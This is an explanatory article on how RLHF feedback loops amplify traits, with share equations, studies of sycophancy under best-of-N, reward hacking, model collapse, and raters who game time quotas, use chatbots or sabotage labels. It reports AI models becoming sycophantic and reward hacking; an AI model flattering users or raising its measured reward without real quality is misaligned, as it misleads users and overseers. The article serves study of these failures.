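# Feedback loops in reward signals: how reviewers' ratings can amplify unintended model behaviour, and how audits of the metric can stop it

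## What is a reward feedback loop, and what are its parts?

A reward feedback loop is a cycle in the training of an AI model. Reviewers rate the model's outputs, training pushes the model towards whatever earned high ratings, and the model's new outputs go back to the reviewers and into later training data. The cycle improves the model when the ratings track quality, but if they even slightly favour some other trait, each round can produce more of that trait. "Reviewer" here means any person or program whose judgement feeds into training, such as a paid rater, a user who presses a thumbs-up button, or an automated judge.

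Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer factual questions and pays raters for each answer they approve. At first, 40 of every 100 answers sound confident and 60 hedge. Raters have to look into each caveat in a hedged answer, while a confident answer seems complete and takes half as long to check. Raters who want a decent hourly wage therefore approve the confident answers and skip many of the hedged ones. The company trains the next version on these approvals, and the assistant sounds more confident, though nobody at the company asked for that. Confident answers rise to 60 in 100, then to 90 in the version after. Approvals and raters' pay rise with each version, but the number of correct answers stays at 72 in 100.

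### How ratings change a model

Training from human feedback, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first show it good answers to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), either humans or existing models write those answers at the company.

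Then the ratings come in. The developer samples several outputs to the same prompt, and a reviewer looks at two of them and picks the better one. Many such comparisons go into training a second model, the reward model, which puts a single number on any output so that the differences between numbers predict the reviewers' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the formula in wide use, the Bradley–Terry model:

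P(reviewers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward of output A. If two outputs have equal rewards, the formula predicts that reviewers will choose each one half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, they will choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten points to every output changes nothing. The formula has no term for accuracy or helpfulness, so the reward model fits reviewers' choices whatever the reasons behind them.

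Reinforcement learning uses the reward model as a reward signal, a number given to each output during training. The model writes answers, the signal scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this could drag the model a long way from where it began, so developers subtract a penalty for distance. The goal then becomes to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

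where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: how strongly training pushes towards high scores. A cheaper method leaves the model alone, draws N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-N, and there a larger N means more pressure.

Real systems add up several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answer, and notes that the relative weights shape what comes out. (One update to GPT-4o in 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the mix.)

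In the last step, answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning can go into the fine-tuning set for a later model, or into a later batch of comparisons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) mentions both routes when it explains how a habit of using goblin metaphors spread through the company's models. Something similar happens in public. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and only enlarged pictures enter the JourneyDB dataset (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, 2024).

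Reuse of this kind adds optimisation pressure of its own, even if nobody ever computes a reward. Ferbach and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which each new model trains only on the outputs users picked and fits them perfectly. If users choose among very many candidates each time, t rounds of retraining give the same model as reinforcement learning with β equal to t.

### The five links

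A category is any recognisable kind of output, such as flattering answers, answers containing a certain word, or the confident answers at the invented company. The full loop requires five things to happen to the same category.

1. Reviewers favour it.
2. The reward signal learns the preference.
3. The model produces more of it.
4. Reviewers see more of it.
5. The outputs enter later training.

A reviewer's preference for a category of output, such as confident-sounding answers, enters the reward through mixed pairs, which are comparisons where exactly one of the two outputs belongs to the category. Only these comparisons can raise or lower the category's reward relative to other outputs. If both answers sound confident, the reviewer's choice carries no information about confidence. The result is a reward gap, which is the average reward inside the category minus the average reward outside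 it.

Shapira and colleagues measured this gap for sycophantic answers, meaning answers that endorse a user's false belief. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The same work showed the next link in the loop, where optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward. As N grew, best-of-N picked agreeing answers more often on prompts where they had the higher average score, and less often where they had the lower one. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias back to the raters' preferences.

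Reviewers then see more of the category, partly because it makes up a larger share of the answers. They also have fewer chances to vote it down, because fewer pairs are mixed, with one answer from the category and one from outside it. If half of all answers are confident, half of all random pairs are mixed. If 90% are confident, only 18% of pairs are mixed. In another 81%, both answers are confident, so a rater who has grown tired of the tone can't choose an answer without it.

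Reviewers' tastes may shift as well. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, built a mathematical model in which users' preferences move slightly after every round towards the average features of a generative model's current outputs. If the generative model trains only on outputs that users pick, an item that starts with a large enough advantage becomes the only thing it produces. Wei and colleagues assume this shift in taste, and the evidence they cite for it comes largely from people whose vocabulary and opinions changed when they wrote with AI help. Paid raters might change in the same way, but that is a guess.

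A feedback loop can also operate without reviewers looking at the model's new outputs. OpenAI lists five steps in the goblin case, none of which includes such a review: the reward favours a playful style, some rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, the tic appears more often in the model's outputs, those outputs are used for fine-tuning, and the model produces the tic even more readily. This kind of loop is driven by an old preference, stored first in the reward signal and then in the data. If reviewers do rate the new outputs, each batch of ratings can renew or correct that preference. Two people who report "a feedback loop" may therefore mean different things, so it is useful to ask which steps they observed.

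### When a category drifts

Growth in a category is harmful when it is a drifting category, one whose answers keep earning reward while moving away from the target quality, which is whatever the developer wanted the ratings to measure. Growth alone is not a fault. If confident answers were simply better, the company would want more of them.

At the invented company, the target quality is accuracy. At the start, 36 of the 40 confident answers were correct (90%), compared with 36 of the 60 hedged answers (60%), so raters who favoured confident answers were also favouring accurate ones. Two versions later, 68 of the 90 confident answers are correct (about 76%), as are 4 of the 10 hedged answers. The assistant still gets 72 of the 100 answers right, but it has mostly stopped hedging on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Raters keep approving its answers because they respond to the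 confident tone.

An analyst who looked only at the early data would have correctly found a strong correlation between confidence and accuracy, but that correlation stopped holding once training began to rely on it.

### Two metrics, one click

A metric is a measurement that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly. The invented company uses approval of the model's outputs as a metric for accuracy, and approved answers per hour as a metric for how carefully reviewers rate. Each click that approves an answer counts toward both metrics.

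Problems with the raters' metric get into the model through the labels. Gaming a metric means raising the measured score without delivering the quality it stands for, and a rater can game the hourly count by approving whatever is quick to approve. Each approval is also a training label, which records that an answer was approved but not why. The reward model therefore learns which answers save raters time, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce more of them.

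Careless rating would do less damage of this kind than gaming. A rater who clicks at random adds noise, which shrinks the reward gap between confident and hedged answers towards zero and weakens the training signal. Gaming biases comparison after comparison in the same direction, so more data only reinforces the bias in the reward model. A routine check of how well the reward model predicts unseen approvals won't catch this bias, because the raters are consistent and the model will predict their approvals very well.

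Pay and quotas are one source of bias in ratings, but bias can also appear when raters are not trying to game the system. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of raters who struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists ran into the problem with the output metric in the 1970s. Central banks had begun to use the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate with the steadiest relationship to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any regular pattern seen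 in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control.

Goodhart intended his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" contains the first reference to the law, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976. Most people quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

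Campbell's law dates from the mid-1970s and is named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples resembles the invented company. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring learning and the teaching got worse.

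Goodhart's law describes how confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy. Campbell's law fits the raters better, because their pay scheme corrupted the approval data and changed how they did the job. Wang and Huang apply the same two names to AI systems. In a "Goodhart regime" a system games a fixed evaluation, while in a "Campbell regime" it degrades the evaluation itself. They conjecture that systems move from the first regime to the second above some threshold of capability. In a reward feedback loop, the reviewers' incentives can degrade the evaluation even when the model is below that threshold.

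### Reward hacking and model collapse

Two better-known problems look like a reward feedback loop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking roughly as training that finds outputs which raise the measured reward while making the true objective worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical curve in which the learned reward can keep climbing as optimisation pressure rises, while true preference levels off and then falls. It cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model as the measure of true preference.

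Plain reward hacking can happen while the reward model is frozen, with reviewers seeing none of the new outputs and none of those outputs returning as training data. New ratings should often help against it, because reviewers who are shown the strange high-scoring outputs will mark them down. In a reward feedback loop, the new ratings may come from the same reviewers under the same incentives, and then they make the fault worse. Plain reward hacking can also turn into a feedback loop if outputs that exploited a fixed reward are later used as fine-tuning data.

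Model collapse can occur without a reward signal. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term for what happens when models train indiscriminately on the output of earlier models. Rare content disappears first, because a finite sample often misses it and the next model cannot learn what the sample leaves out. The researchers fine-tuned successive versions of a small language model, each on text from its predecessor. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

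In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, only one output survives, and chance determines which. An output that starts with 5% of the total has a 5% chance of being the one that survives. In the idealised loop of Ferbach and colleagues, reviewers' selection replaces chance, and the outputs with the highest reward survive. This would happen even with unlimited samples, which would eliminate the sampling error that causes collapse in the simplest case.

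Model collapse and a reward loop are hard to tell apart from their symptoms alone. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list the warning signs of collapse as less varied wording, growing weight on the most common words and worse performance on rare subjects. A reward loop that has run for a while could show all of these. The reward gap is a better way to distinguish them. If the kind of output that is spreading also scores higher than the output it displaces, reviewers or the reward signal are probably driving the spread.

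## How does a slight preference become a large share of the output?

Suppose that 1 in every 100 answers from an assistant opens by praising the user's question. When reviewers compare one of these with an answer that skips the praise, they choose the one with praise 62 times out of 100. A manager who watched one reviewer for an afternoon would probably miss such a slight preference. But if the company trains the next model on the winning answers and repeats the process, nearly half of all answers will open with praise after 20 rounds.

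### The simplest loop

In each round, a reviewer sees two random answers from the current model and keeps one. The next model trains only on the kept answers and reproduces their proportions exactly. Let p be the category's share of the current model's answers, and let w be the fraction of mixed pairs (one answer from the category and one from outside it) in which the reviewer keeps the answer from the category.

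Both answers belong to the category with probability p², and then the reviewer has to keep one from the category. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and the category wins a fraction w of those. Together that makes p² + 2p(1 − p)w, which rearranges to

next share = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

Here is the praise example, with p = 1% and w = 0.62. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Round | Share of answers with praise | Share of pairs that are mixed | Gain in the next round (percentage points) |
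|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 8% | 15% | 1.8 |
| 15 | 21% | 33% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 25 | 74% | 38% | 4.6 |
| 30 | 91% | 16% | 1.9 |

Early on, the share grows by about 24% per round, so a share of 1% rises to only about 1.24%. The gains are largest when the share is near 50%, where half of all pairs are mixed. After that they shrink, because fewer pairs give reviewers a choice.

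The share of answers containing praise grows if w is above one half and shrinks if it is below, and it changes faster the further w is from one half. At w = 0.52, praise would need a little under 120 rounds to reach half of all answers, compared with 21 at w = 0.62. So whether a 52% preference matters depends mostly on how many rounds the company runs.

A rare category can also disappear by chance. If reviewers keep only 100 answers per round, there is a 29% chance that the first batch contains no praise, and then the habit ends immediately. If they keep 10,000, this almost never happens.

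### More candidates, and where the loop ends

Reviewers sometimes choose from more than two outputs, and this speeds things up. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.49. Ferbach and colleagues extend the formula to K candidates, so that each one's chance of being the reviewer's pick is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. With two candidates, no output can more than double its share in one round, and with K candidates the limit is a factor of K. When K is very large, the update becomes simple:

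next share of an output = current share × e^r / (average of e^r)

In the praise example, this multiplies the odds of praise by 1.63 every round. The share reaches 57% after 10 rounds and over 99% after 20, although the reviewers' taste doesn't change.

By the same formula, repeated selection amounts to reinforcement learning. Each round of selection multiplies an output's share by e^r, up to a constant, so t rounds multiply its original share by e^(tr). Reinforcement learning with a distance penalty multiplies the original share by e^(βr), so the two match when β equals t and the penalty has weight 1/t. After 20 rounds, the penalty has a twentieth of the weight it had after the first, even if the change in each round looked small.

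Where does this end? Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (maximum of e^r)

The average reward therefore keeps rising until all remaining outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum, the variance of the reward falls to zero, and the model produces only top-scoring outputs, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. These outputs can still vary, but only in traits that don't affect the reward.

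The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit and that the starting model occasionally produces the top-scoring outputs, since selection can't create an output that the model never produces. It also assumes that no fresh data enters the loop. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed real data back in at every round, the reward still rose, but the process stayed stable.

They tested the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices selected 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

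That is unsurprising, since the reward favoured aeroplanes. A second experiment is more relevant to reward loops because its reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whichever class that was. The class shares still grew increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A category can spread without anyone preferring it if it tends to occur with something that reviewers do prefer.

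### Does disagreement among reviewers help?

So far all reviewers have shared one taste. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add reviewers who are noisy and differ from one another. They found that retraining on curated outputs alone still converges on whatever appeals most to reviewers once their differences are averaged out. They also found that this result is unstable, meaning that a small change in the reward can produce a completely different end state. For example, if two categories are exactly tied for the top reward, both survive, but if one then gets a tiny bonus, the other eventually disappears.

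*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It also studies curation by people with conflicting preferences, and it proves that the model can settle on a stable mixture in which each group's favourites keep a share close to that group's share of the choices.

The two results are compatible because the papers model disagreement differently. Zhao and colleagues add an independent random deviation to each candidate, so differences in taste average out. Falahati and colleagues assign each choice to one of two groups, each with a consistent taste, so a reviewer who dislikes praise will keep picking the plain answer as long as one is available, however common praise becomes.

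The theorems of Falahati and colleagues apply to large pools of candidates and require that neither camp finds the other's favourites very appealing. Suppose 62% of reviewers always choose praise when they can, and 38% always avoid it when they can. With a huge pool, the share of praise settles at 62%. With four candidates it settles at about 72%, and with three at 86%. With two candidates, the minority can affect the result only when the pair is mixed, so the share equation applies again with w = 0.62, and praise takes over completely. Comparing answers two at a time, the standard format for collecting preferences, therefore gives the minority the least protection.

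The loop can also continue despite deliberate interference. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the reward that genuine users care about can still climb to its maximum despite some noise and malicious choices. The guarantee fails if the malicious data makes the curated choices correlate negatively with that reward.

### One round with a reward model

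In RLHF, a reward model stands between the reviewers and the training, so the win rate w no longer gives the next share directly. Shapira and colleagues worked out what replaces it. For any trait that a response can have, one round of optimisation changes the trait's average frequency by

covariance of the trait with e^(βr) / average of e^(βr)

where β is the optimisation pressure, and the model before the round supplies the outputs for both the covariance and the average. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to have a higher weight e^(βr) than outputs without it. In that case the trait spreads.

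For a category, which an output either belongs to or doesn't, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / M

where M₁ is the average of e^(βr) inside the category, M₀ the average outside it, and M the average over everything.

The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the share equation, is 0.25 when the category makes up half of the output and about 0.01 when it makes up 1%. If a model almost never agrees with users who get a particular fact wrong, one round of training will barely change that, even if agreement earns a higher reward. The factor also slows the growth of a habit that already appears in nearly all of the output. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes this in repeated RLHF, where a bias grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth. By then, both responses in most of the newly added pairs had the bias.

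However, a small p(1 − p) does little to limit growth over many rounds. Each round's gain is small in percentage points but large relative to the category's current share, which is how 1% became 46% in the praise example.

Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in share ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Under the mean-gap condition, a small amount of optimisation will make the category more common if the reward gap is positive. An auditor can check whether the gap is positive by scoring a sample of outputs, without training a model.

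Under strong pressure, the average reward is no longer a reliable guide, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where the direction reverses, and ordinary numbers are enough to produce it. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and half correct them. Every flattering answer gets a reward of 1. One correction in 100 is outstanding and gets 10, while the rest get 0. The average correction therefore gets 0.1, so the reward gap favours flattery by 0.9.

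At β = 0.1, flattery rises from 50% to 52%. It falls to 40% at β = 0.5 and to about 1% at β = 1, because the few corrections with outstanding scores make up a growing share of the output. If the labels were swapped, a reward model that prefers corrections on average could still produce a flatterer, because a few flattering answers would have extremely high scores. A short trial run at low β would then show flattery falling, even though it would rise at higher β.

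Best-of-N selection follows the same pattern, except that it depends on an output's rank by reward, not the size of its lead. An output's weight is the fraction of outputs it matches or beats, raised to the power N − 1. For N = 2, the result is exactly the share equation, with w now the chance that an output from the category outscores one from outside it. As N grows, the result depends more on which category supplies the highest-scoring outputs.

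### How votes become a reward gap

A reward model can learn whether to favour a category only from mixed pairs, in which one output belongs to the category and the other does not. What it learns depends on the log-odds of each comparison, so the overall win rate is not enough to predict it. If an output beats another with probability P, the log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero for an even contest, 0.49 for a 62% chance and −4.6 for a 1% chance. Shapira and colleagues proved that, if reviewers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there is enough data, the reward gap equals the average log-odds across mixed pairs.

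Averaging log-odds gives lopsided losses a lot of weight. Suppose that 90% of praising answers are pleasant and beat a plain answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Praising answers then win 54% of their comparisons with plain ones, yet their reward gap is negative, at about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen even if a category of answers wins nearly all of its comparisons, if its rare losses are lopsided enough.

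The same votes can push a model in opposite directions, depending on how the developer uses them. If the developer retrains directly on the winning answers, praise becomes more common, because answers with praise win 54% of the time. If the developer trains a reward model and optimises gently against it, praise becomes less common. With harder optimisation, past a β of roughly 0.1, praise becomes more common again, because by then training has suppressed the gushing answers and the remaining pleasant ones score higher than the plain ones. To predict the direction, an auditor therefore needs to know the win rate, the spread of the rewards and the planned optimisation pressure.

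Reviewers' real choices may also not fit the formula. They might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores with one score per answer can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four possible answers in which the average log-odds favour one category by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model puts that category 0.07 behind. The rule still holds when the bias is large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

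### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory in their sycophancy experiment and found that the reward gap favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The prompts came from question sets with known answers. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

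The gap was in favour of agreement slightly more often when the user challenged the assistant. Results were similar across the three public reward models, which had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. Size alone did not seem to help, though commercial reward models can be much larger.

Best-of-N shifted sycophancy in the direction the gap predicted, even though the researchers ran it on a different model from the ones that wrote the scored answers. This is decent evidence that the gap comes from the reward model rather than from a quirk of one set of answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, although this is a single comparison.

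The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers got agreeing answers by telling the model to support the user's view, and correcting answers by telling it to put accuracy first. The two sets probably also differ in warmth, length and confidence. The experiment did not control for tone, so some of the measured preference for flattery may be a preference for an encouraging tone.

It also covers only one pass of selection. No reviewer rated the flattering answers that best-of-N picked, and no later model trained on them.

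### Do language models follow this arithmetic over many rounds?

The theory makes some strong assumptions. For the retraining loop, it assumes that each new model copies its training data perfectly, reviewers' tastes stay fixed and no outside data enters. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons for training the reward model and perfect optimisation against it. Few experiments have run language models through enough rounds to show how much these assumptions matter.

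The most useful check comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical and blissful tone, or sycophancy, then trained each generation on the outputs of the one before. In the first set of experiments, nobody selected among the outputs, which corresponds to w = 0.5, where the share equation predicts no change.

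Usually the trait held steady or faded. With enough data, the blissful tone stayed level for at least 20 cycles. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also hard to reproduce with chat answers. In one case superstition grew, but none of ten reruns with different random seeds repeated the growth.

The fading departs from the equation, which assumes that copying loses nothing. When copying does lose something, a loop can grow only if the preference is strong enough to outweigh the loss. In the praise example, the category grows by 24% per round at first, so losing a fifth of the praising answers at each retraining would stop the growth. A very slight preference may therefore never grow in practice, even though in the equation it always dominates eventually.

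In the second set of experiments, Roe and colleagues added a preference using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In every pair, they labelled the latest model's answer as better and the original model's answer as worse. When each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights, the trait grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original weights and trained on the newest data.

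The share equation can't explain that difference because it assumes that a model ends up matching its data wherever it starts. A short training run on a small dataset moves the model only part of the way towards matching the data. "We retrain on user feedback" can describe either procedure, but these results suggest that only one of them carries much risk of compounding.

Strong growth in a trait also tended to spoil the text. One superstitious model ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis, which any reviewer would notice. The damage was milder under continual DPO, where sentences became very short but the answers stayed fairly coherent. This milder damage is more worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice it. However, the experiments used an artificial preference in which the newer answer always won. People might well stop choosing a trait once it became extreme.

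Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, used a judge closer to an ordinary reviewer. They put a 7-billion-parameter model through four rounds of preference training. In each round, the model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 new prompts, and a separate preference model picked the better one. The average answer grew from 1,409 characters before these rounds to 1,709 after them. When the model judged its own answers instead, the average reached 2,412.

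Other features also changed. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o name the most prominent feature of each answer, such as clarity or tone, and the final mix of features was far from the original one. The model's length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark rose from about 10% to 13%, but over the same rounds its preferences matched human judgements of honesty and harmlessness less and less.

One would expect a reward loop to produce this pattern, in which the favoured features accumulate and the headline score rises while something else gets worse. But Kim and colleagues did not report how often longer answers won their comparisons when quality was equal. Without that number, it is hard to say how much of the extra length came from a bias in the judge and how much from answers that were longer because they were better.

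## How do reviewers game the measures they are judged by, and can they be checked?

Whether a category spreads depends on how often reviewers pick it in mixed pairs, and for paid reviewers that win rate depends partly on the terms of the job. A company can't see how carefully a reviewer read two answers, so it bases pay and dismissals on how many tasks reviewers finish, how long they take, whether they agree with colleagues, and what another contractor thinks of their work. A reviewer can improve any of these measures without judging better.

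### What the job rewards

AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* in September 2025. They surveyed 160 American data workers, interviewed 15 of them, and found a median wage of $15 an hour. They recruited through social media and workers' own networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented. Some respondents moderate content or rate search results. Pay varies enormously across the industry, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who earn $150 an hour or more.

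In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. Six months into her job, one rater of Google's Gemini models had her time limit cut from 30 minutes per task to 15, according to a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. In those 15 minutes, she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

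A tight timer rewards reviewers for approving whatever is quick to check and for skipping tasks. More than 60% of workers at least occasionally skipped or passed on tasks because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week. If they skip long or difficult answers, the reward model gets fewer labels on those answers. Google had encouraged raters to pass on specialised material they weren't qualified to judge, but according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed the policy in late 2024 and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. That produces more labels on hard material, but those labels may reflect tone and layout more than substance.

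Pay per task has a similar effect. James (2026) reviews annotation research in *Counting on Consensus* and notes that flat rates give slow, careful workers very low effective wages. At a hypothetical rate of $2 per task, someone who spends six minutes on each earns $20 an hour, and someone who spends twelve earns $10. Some real schemes are harsher. A former worker for Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, said that tasks on certain projects expired after an hour and then paid nothing. On another project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into failing, and earned nothing if it didn't fail. Workers running out of time would probably be tempted to count a borderline answer as a failure.

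A company can try to reward speed only after checking quality. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, gave each task to two people and scored them on who finished faster, but anyone whose first submission failed quality control got zero. An inspector could check the documents they produced against a brief. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that there is often nothing to check a preference between two chatbot answers against. Companies therefore fall back on agreement between reviewers and on tasks with known answers.

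Agreement scores reward reviewers for guessing what their employer or other reviewers will say. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT used a soft cut-off against annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate quality-control team could exclude graders who failed attention checks or agreed too little with the others. Both rules screen out people who are not trying. They also make an unusual but correct judgement risky for anyone who wants to keep the job.

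Review by other contractors rewards work that looks good to a second reader, who may also be in a hurry. One Outlier worker with business expertise said a non-expert had marked down their response. Managers often preferred not to handle such appeals, and told workers that "it's a numbers game" and their average would recover if they submitted more good work. People on these wages have a lot to lose. Of the workers surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension.

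Only 14% said that the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. This vagueness may not make gaming harder, because reviewers can see a timer even when they don't know the quality standard. Speed may therefore be the one target everybody understands.

### Contractors who let AI do the work

The clearest recent reporting on gaming is *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it the surest way to get removed, and said of a group of thousands that "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which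 cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

OpenAI's projects use a second layer of contractors to review the first. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, and bar them from using any AI in their own reviewing, including Grammarly and AI translation. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work that arrives suspiciously fast, and they should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell a suspect what gave them away, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Mercor, a staffing company that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

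If a contractor copies a chatbot's rating, the company isn't getting the human judgement it paid for. If a hundred contractors use the same chatbot, and it rates long, tidy answers highly, their ratings will all favour such answers and look like agreement between independent people. The model in training is also partly grading itself if it is related to the chatbot.

A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose outputs at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating prompts too.

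### Noise and tilt

The effect of bad labels depends on what they have in common. Suppose reviewers compare pairs of answers, one confident and one hedged, where the hedged answer is better. Attentive reviewers pick the hedged answer 70% of the time. Now suppose some of their judgements are replaced with those of people who flip a coin, people who work out what an attentive reviewer would pick and choose the opposite, or people who always pick the confident answer to save time.

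| Share of judgements replaced | Hedged answer wins: coin flips | Hedged answer wins: sabotage | Hedged answer wins: confident shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 30% | 64% | 58% | 49% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 35% |

Random judgements pull the win rate towards 50% but never past it, so the company can compensate by buying more labels. If half the judgements are random, it needs about four and a half times as many labels to detect the preference with the same certainty. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this as one of its models of an annotator, who judges properly with some probability and otherwise labels at random.

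The shortcut reverses the preference once reviewers use it for about 29% of judgements, and collecting more labels can't fix that. In this example, the shortcut does more damage than sabotage because it always favours the same side, whereas a saboteur who inverts honest judgements is only as consistent as those judgements.

Real carelessness probably falls somewhere between these columns. A tired reviewer may notice tone and length without effort but stop checking facts. The labels then lose information about accuracy but not about tone, so even a weak preference for a confident tone can decide the comparison.

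### Agreement can hide a shared error

An agreement check catches coin-flippers fairly well, but it can be worse than useless against a shared shortcut. The usual statistic for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the mixed pairs above, suppose the confident answer appears first half the time, so that chance agreement is 50%. Two reviewers who always pick the confident answer agree on every pair, so their kappa is 1. Two attentive reviewers who judge independently agree on 58% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.16. If an attentive reviewer joins a team whose other members always pick the confident answer, they agree with each of them 30% of the time, for a kappa of −0.4. A company that drops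 whoever agrees least with the others would drop the only attentive reviewer on that team.

The contrast would be less stark in real batches, which also contain easy pairs on which everybody agrees. According to James, agreement shows reliability, meaning that people apply a scheme consistently, but not that they are measuring the right thing. Biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and tight deadlines may raise it "for the wrong reasons" by pushing people towards superficial judgements. Reviewers who are doing fine may still disagree because a question is ambiguous.

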